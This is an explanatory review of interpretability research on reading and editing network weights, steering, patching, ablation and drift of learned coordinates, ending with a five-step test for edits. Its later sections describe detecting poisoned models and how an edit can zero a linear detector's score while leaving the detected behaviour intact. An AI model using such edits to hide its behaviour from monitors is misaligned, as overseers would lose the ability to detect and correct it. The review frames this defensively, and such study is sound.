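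*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the reading results in a three-day project by a team at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra identified the right game in 12 of 12 attempts, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. But the networks' inputs were grids with labelled channels, such as "agent" and "obstacles", so each first-layer weight belonged to a known object at a known position, and a person can see much the same thing in a simple heatmap of those weights.

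Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three new games. Astra recovered the layout of every board but usually not how the game worked. In Whac-A-Mole, the agent hits a mole by choosing "do nothing". Astra identified the nine holes but wrongly inferred that the agent collected moles by stepping on them. It could interpret readout vectors in a frame with labelled axes, but was much worse at determining what the network did with the information.

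In other tests, Kundu gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 networks that take an Atari console's memory as input. That memory has no spatial layout, and Claude named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. When asked which language each of three small text models had learned, Claude said English in all 15 runs, although only one of the models had trained on English. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes this kind of reading as "local arithmetic plus priors".

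The residual stream of a language model has no labelled axes except through the embedding and unembedding. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to tell a poisoned language model from a clean one by reading the weights, without running any code. Astra was right in 10 of 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training. When the poison came at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10, which could be luck. It never identified the trigger phrase or the bad behaviour.

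The MIT post describes a repair to Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Limited to 50 forward passes on practice problems, Astra traced the loops to one direction that feed-forward layers 15 and 19 write, and subtracted it from 64 output columns in each layer. Like a DV-Lens edit, this one uses a single write vector, and the model's own neurons determine when it acts. Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude, which edited different weights. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

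| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra: remove the loop direction in layers 15 and 19 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude: rescale the final normalisation and the scores of two tokens | 6.7% | 51.4% to 58.1% |
| Only the rescaled normalisation from Claude's edits | 6.7% | 20.9% to 22.1% |

The two tokens were "Wait" and the one that marks the end of the model's reasoning. Rescaling the normalisation only makes the model's choice of tokens more random, which helps it escape from loops. Neither edit necessarily made the model better at mathematics, and Goworek and colleagues cite a critic who found that the gain from Astra's edit shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

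Two unrelated edits fixed the same fault about equally well, so the success of Astra's edit is weak evidence that the loop direction is the right coordinate for looping. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that a model may find such edits by search rather than by understanding. Broader tests suggest that repairs like this are still rare. On *WeightBench*, a benchmark of 42 tasks (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), leading models could read small networks and write working controllers without running them. But they couldn't reliably patch language models, and they couldn't tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

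## What goes wrong when readout, intervention and edit disagree

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the best readout of sentiment was w = (0.5, 1) and the mean difference was Δμ = (2, 1). Suppose the later layers respond along a third vector, g = (1, −0.5), so that adding v to the activation changes how favourable the text is by g·v.

| Step added to the activation | Change in the score w·h | Change in behaviour |
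|---|---|---|
| w = (0.5, 1) | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.625Δμ = (1.25, 0.625) | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| g = (1, −0.5) | 0 | 1.25 |

A monitor that computes w·h gives the same reading after all three steps, even though the first doesn't change the text, the second does, and the third changes it most.

On ordinary reviews, w still works as a detector. The favourable class averages 2 higher on w·h and 1.5 higher on g·h, so the score predicts the behaviour. An intervention can break this association because it can produce activations that ordinary text doesn't. A second readout, of the first coordinate alone, would distinguish the three steps, because that coordinate rises by 0.5, 1.25 and 1 respectively.

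### Steering that changes the answer but not the state

Steering can change a model's output without recreating the internal state that normally leads to that output. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, began with a case where an intervention does change the state. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one, including one bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had just written this bit, they shifted the activation toward the opposite value by adding a mean difference restricted to 16 dimensions, while the written token stayed the same.

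If the model uses the edited bit, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80 per cent of cases under one set of rules and 91 per cent under another, compared with about 2 per cent for edits of the same rank in random subspaces. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the predicted state changed to match. This is strong evidence that the edit altered a value the model used in later computation, and didn't just favour one answer.

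Shih and colleagues then examined ordinary steering, using a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples of the task. Half of the prompts were correct, and the other half had the answers shuffled among the examples. The steering vector, a *function vector*, was the average output on correct prompts of the attention heads that help most with the task. They added it to the last token of the shuffled prompts. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every layer after it. The table shows how much each intervention favoured the right answer, as a share of the reference effect.

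| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The natural change is the distance between the activations on the correct prompt and those on the shuffled prompt. At full strength, the function vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change. A probe fitted to ordinary activations has to extrapolate well beyond them to score an activation displaced that far.

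The ratios need careful interpretation, though, because the interventions were at blocks 7 and 8, where the last token's activation may not yet contain much information about the task. Later layers could still retrieve it from the examples earlier in the prompt, which would explain both the small natural change and the failure of the one-layer replacement. The experiment shows that steering doesn't recreate the model's own activation at the layer where it is applied, but the task state could be elsewhere or form in a later layer.

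Two further tests suggest that steering doesn't create a lasting task state. Subtracting the vector a few layers later removed its effect. When Shih and colleagues reassigned the output labels, the unsteered models followed the new assignment, but the effect of steering didn't reverse, so part of that effect was tied to particular words.

The two models also differed in how specific the vector's effect was. In Llama, four other vectors of the same length had effects of at most 0.085. In Qwen, a random vector had an effect of only 0.175, but three structured vectors, including the function vector of another task, had effects of 0.612 to 0.665, larger than that of the intended vector. A comparison with random vectors alone would have made the Qwen vector look specific.

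### Patching through an inactive pathway

*Activation patching* runs a model on one prompt with an activation taken from another, to see whether the answer follows. Researchers often replace only the component along a unit vector v:

h_B → h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

Here the method uses v both to read the difference between the prompts and to write it, so it assumes the strong claim. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can mislead in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

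Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later layer uses it. The second coordinate does affect the output, but it is 0 on both prompts. Patching along v = (1, 1)/√2 from A into B moves the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because the patch turns a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second. Replacing B's whole activation with A's gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged.

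Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. They expect such pairs to be common among feed-forward neurons, because the matrix that writes the neurons' output to the stream maps many combinations of activations to zero. When there are four times as many neurons as stream dimensions, at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space have no effect on the stream. Using distributed alignment search, they found an apparently meaningful direction in a GPT-2 layer, even though earlier work had judged that layer nearly irrelevant to the task. They also found a direction that held up under further tests, and they argue that patching in the residual stream is less prone to the problem.

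Makelov and colleagues show that patching activations along one vector is approximately equivalent to a rank-one weight edit. This could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where causal tracing found little evidence of them, since an edit can create a new path from the subject to the answer whether or not the layer stores the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". The original test compares patching along v with patching along v_r, which is v without the part that the next matrix ignores. If patching along v_r has a much smaller effect, v counts as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply this test to a toy network from the original paper, in which an input x produces the hidden values (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues consider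 the direction (0, 0, 1) faithful and (1, 1, 0)/√2 illusory. The table shows the result of patching along each direction from x = 5 into x = 1.

| Direction v | Patched hidden values | Output | Output with v_r only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 1.8 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.6 |

The supposedly faithful direction loses more of its effect than the illusory one. Wu and colleagues add that the original code rescales v_r to length one, which they say would make the discrepancy larger. In this network, rescaling removes the discrepancy, because the output is then 5 for both directions. The objection to the test still holds here, because a test that gives the same result for both directions can't distinguish them.

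The two rows do differ in their hidden values. No input produces either patched activation, but in the first row the mismatch is in h₁, which has no effect on the output. In the second row, h₂ is 2 instead of its usual constant value of 0, and this accounts for the entire change. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) draws this distinction more generally. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) summarises it as the difference between harmless divergence, which stays in directions that don't affect behaviour, and pernicious divergence, which activates hidden pathways.

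Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. In the feed-forward layers of GPT-2, patching changed the answer as intended in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, while the unpatched model solves the task 91.6 per cent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much patching narrowed the gap between the two answers' scores. It is mathematically possible for an inactive pathway to change an answer, but these figures make it less clear how often one is strong enough to do so in practice.

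*Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a patch along v is never longer than the natural difference between the two activations, so checking the length of an edit doesn't solve the problem. Comparing the patch with replacement of the whole activation is more informative, because replacing the whole activation doesn't change it along dormant directions. This comparison isn't decisive either, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also has a larger effect than the whole replacement. *Parasite Features* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about causal abstraction, the framework behind many patching experiments, and describes features that pass the framework's check through spurious pathways.

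Another option is to choose subspaces by a criterion other than patching success. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces whose contents are nearly independent. In the two-prompt example, the components along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are always equal, so replacing one and keeping the other creates a combination that never occurs. A method that requires independence would reject this split.

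### Other components offset an ablation

Researchers often estimate what a component contributes by *ablating* it, which means deleting its output or replacing it with a constant. Later components frequently change in ways that offset the loss, an effect called self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair is mostly not a response to damage, because some later components were already counteracting the component before the ablation and stop when the signal that causes them to do so disappears.

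Suppose a neuron adds 6 to the margin of the right answer over the wrong one, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2. Removing the first neuron's signal removes both effects, so the margin falls by 4. An ablation study would underestimate the first neuron's direct effect and make the second seem to compensate for the loss, although it had only stopped subtracting.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually. They paired true statements with false ones and recorded a neuron's value on both. If m is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is the value on the partner statement minus the value on the current one, then setting the neuron to v is a dose of

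λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Their hypothesis is that a later component's contribution to the margin is a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the ablated neuron. They call a component with negative γ a counterweight.

In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the true-or-false verdict. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, though the researchers acknowledge that any smooth response might have passed the test. All four models did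 the same task, and the researchers selected directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may not hold for other components.

The dose formula also shows that deleting a neuron isn't the same as removing its information. If a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, setting it to zero is a dose of −4 on the true statement and +4 on the false one, so deletion exaggerates the signal fourfold on the false statement. A weight edit that deletes the neuron's output has the same problem.

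Counterweights are partly predictable from the weights. The size of γ correlated with the alignment between the first neuron's write vector and the later component's reading weights (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82). Before making an edit, a researcher could use this alignment to find components likely to offset the edit.

### A deletion can replace one rule with another

A low-rank ablation can also damage behaviour that it wasn't meant to touch. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, considers a model that has to treat two kinds of input differently. Its decision score is positive for inputs of kind A and negative for inputs of kind B. If s̄ is the average score of a matched pair of inputs, then deleting some components changes the two scores to

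s_A = s̄ − q + Ψ/2 and s_B = s̄ − q − Ψ/2.

Here q is the average contribution that the deletion removes from the pair, and Ψ is the difference between the inputs that remains afterwards.

Suppose the original scores are 3 and −1, so s̄ = 1. If the deletion removes the whole difference and q is zero, both scores become 1. The model then treats every input as kind A, so it is still right on A, which is half of the inputs, and always wrong on B. Khemais calls this *conditional collapse*. The errors are systematic rather than random, and the model doesn't become less certain. If q is 2 instead, both scores become −1 and the model treats every input as kind B.

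He trained small transformers to look up a value by its key, with a marker to say whether the prompt showed the key itself or a coded version. In one network, deleting a single direction from an attention head made the model decode uncoded keys on 93 per cent of such inputs, while it still answered 96 per cent of the coded ones correctly. Also deleting part of the feed-forward layer in the same block reversed the error. The model then read coded keys literally on 97.7 per cent of such inputs and answered 99.7 per cent of the uncoded ones correctly. For this larger deletion, q was 6.3 in size and s̄ was 4.2, so the formula would predict a reversal.

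Deleting more components can therefore reverse an edit's effect instead of strengthening it. The effects of deletions also aren't additive, because deleting an attention head changes the input to the feed-forward layer after it, and so changes what that layer computes. Over 39 deletions, the theory's predictions became less accurate as this interaction grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. Khemais at first claimed that a clear threshold separated the deletions the theory described well from the rest, but withdrew the claim when it failed on new deletions. The networks were tiny and the tasks artificial, so the experiments show that collapse can happen in trained transformers but not how common it is in language models.

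The theory also explains why patching and ablation can disagree about the same component. Suppose a component contributes 1 to the score on input A and −0.5 on input B, and the score on B is −1. Patching the value from A into B raises the score by 1.5, to 0.5, which changes the decision. Deleting the component raises it by only 0.5, to −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged. The results differ because the two interventions replace the original value with different values. They would still differ if both interventions acted on activations, because Khemais proves that ablating a single component gives the same result whether one edits its weights or its output. In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, patching here is a dose of −1 and deletion is a dose of ⅓.

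### Coordinates that go stale

Coordinates fitted to a model may become inaccurate when its weights change. Ren and colleagues found that the weaker directions of a layer's activations deteriorated quickly under repeated fact edits. Ordinary training can also shift the coordinates.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, followed two unwanted behaviours, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), through further training. For each behaviour they selected a sparse set of feed-forward neurons and fitted a low-dimensional subspace to the neurons' activity. They describe the probability of the behaviour as approximately

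σ(β·(Uᵀx + τ)),

where σ is the logistic function, x is the standardised activity of the selected neurons, U is a basis of the subspace, β is a readout vector within it and τ shifts the threshold. Training can change U, β and τ, or change how often the model enters the relevant part of the subspace.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, reportedly moved the subspace substantially, while training on rewards largely preserved it but changed how often and how strongly the model used it. Recalibrating an existing monitoring probe may be enough if the subspace stays in place, but a new probe is needed if it has moved.

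Glass and colleagues folded steering into model weights and tested whether it survived further training. Besides the edit that shortened answers, they tested one that suppressed a behaviour. They fine-tuned the edited models on general instruction data, in which roughly one example in a thousand opposed the suppression. On average, the suppression lost 69 per cent of its effect, but no run undid more than 0.79 per cent of the weight edit. The amount of the behaviour that returned did not correlate significantly with how far the edited direction recovered.

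The amount lost varied a lot between models. With reward-based training, the average loss was only 2 per cent, but that training used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Glass and colleagues suspect that the behaviour returned through other pathways and that the original vector no longer controls it. They didn't steer the retrained models again to test this. In any case, finding the edit intact in the weights is weak evidence that it still works.

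Moving to another model is a more extreme change. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared separately trained copies of a 104,000-parameter transformer, and nine copies of Pythia-70m that differ in their random starting points. A sparse autoencoder fitted to one copy failed on the others. At most internal layers, its reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation. McCann then fitted one rotation between the activations of each pair of copies. With the rotation, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance in Pythia-70m, close to what it achieved on the copy it was fitted to.

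Steering vectors didn't transfer directly either. In Pythia-70m, three mean-difference vectors changed other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the copy they came from. So a write vector may do more damage in the wrong coordinates than in the right ones. A rotation transforms readout and write vectors in the same way, so in principle one fitted matrix could convert both.

McCann also claims that the rotations are indistinguishable from random ones. This is hard to reconcile with his finding that over 99 per cent of decoder columns at intermediate layers had a close match in the autoencoder of another copy, with an average cosine above 0.9. A random rotation in 512 dimensions would also rotate the decoder columns, leaving most with no close match. These matches may have arisen because the autoencoders started from the same random columns and many of these hardly moved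 during training. The failure of direct transfer and the success of the fitted rotation don't depend on the rotations being random, but both models are very small.

Coordinates also drift within a single training run. An autoencoder trained on Pythia-70m's activations at step 3,000 explained 91 per cent of their variance. On activations from step 143,000, it did worse than predicting the average, but a fitted rotation brought the variance explained back to 73 per cent. In the smaller transformer, the same test between steps 30,000 and 58,000 gave 90 to 95 per cent of variance explained without any correction.

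### An edit can silence a detector and leave the behaviour

The most serious consequence for safety is that a developer could remove the evidence of a behaviour and believe that the behaviour itself was gone. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a developer projects w out of every activation:

h → h − w(w·h)/(w·w).

Projecting the detector's direction w out of the activation h makes the score w·h zero on every input. The behaviour depends on g·h, which the projection leaves unchanged because g·w = 0. The developer could fold this projection into the weights and ship a model that still has the behaviour but never triggers the detector.

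In practice g will rarely be exactly orthogonal to w, so the edit will usually have some effect. If g were (1, 0), the projection would reduce the difference in behaviour between the classes from 2 to 1.2. The detector would still show no difference, so anyone relying on it would overestimate the edit's effect.

A refitted detector would reveal the problem, because a new linear readout can still detect the concept after w is projected out. LEACE would hide the concept even from a refitted linear readout, but it would also remove the average difference in behaviour.

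The risk of mistaking a lower detector score for removal of the behaviour is greater when a developer chooses among many edits by how much they lower one detector's score. Some edits will lower it by removing the behaviour, and others by changing the activations so that the detector no longer detects it, but the score doesn't distinguish between them. Training a model to lower the score carries the same risk. Glass and colleagues' result shows the converse risk, since much of the behaviour had returned while the edit was still visible in the weights.

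### A test procedure

No single measurement catches all of these failures. A reasonable test of a proposed intervention or edit would combine five checks.

1. Compare interventions at an equal side effect. Measure the KL divergence on neutral text and adjust the strength of each candidate until it reaches the same value. Include the readout vector and the mean difference among the candidates, since comparisons at equal side effect have found that the best readout is often not the best vector to add. Report the length of each step relative to the natural change as well. A step 77 times too long may still be useful, but it is poor evidence about how the model normally works.

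2. Run control directions at the same budget. If the chosen vector beats all of 20 random directions, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Shih and colleagues' results for Qwen show why the controls should also include structured vectors, such as mean differences for unrelated concepts. For a subspace found by training, compare the effect with that of replacing the whole activation.

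3. Refit the readout after the edit. Collect new activations from the edited model and train a new probe on them, with labels that don't depend on the old probe. If the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, the edit has moved the information without removing it. A non-linear probe and probes at later layers make this check stricter.

4. Use a second readout that played no part in designing the edit. It should come from different data or a different method, because two probes trained on the same examples may share the same blind spot. In the two-dimensional example, the first coordinate separated steps that w could not distinguish.

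5. Measure the behaviour itself on prompts that nobody used to fit the vectors or choose their strength. These should include different wordings, both sides of any condition that the model has to respect, and cases where the model starts out wrong as well as right. An average can hide a rule that has reversed on half of the inputs. If the behaviour and the readouts disagree, the behaviour should decide whether the edit worked, and the researcher should repeat the test after any further training.
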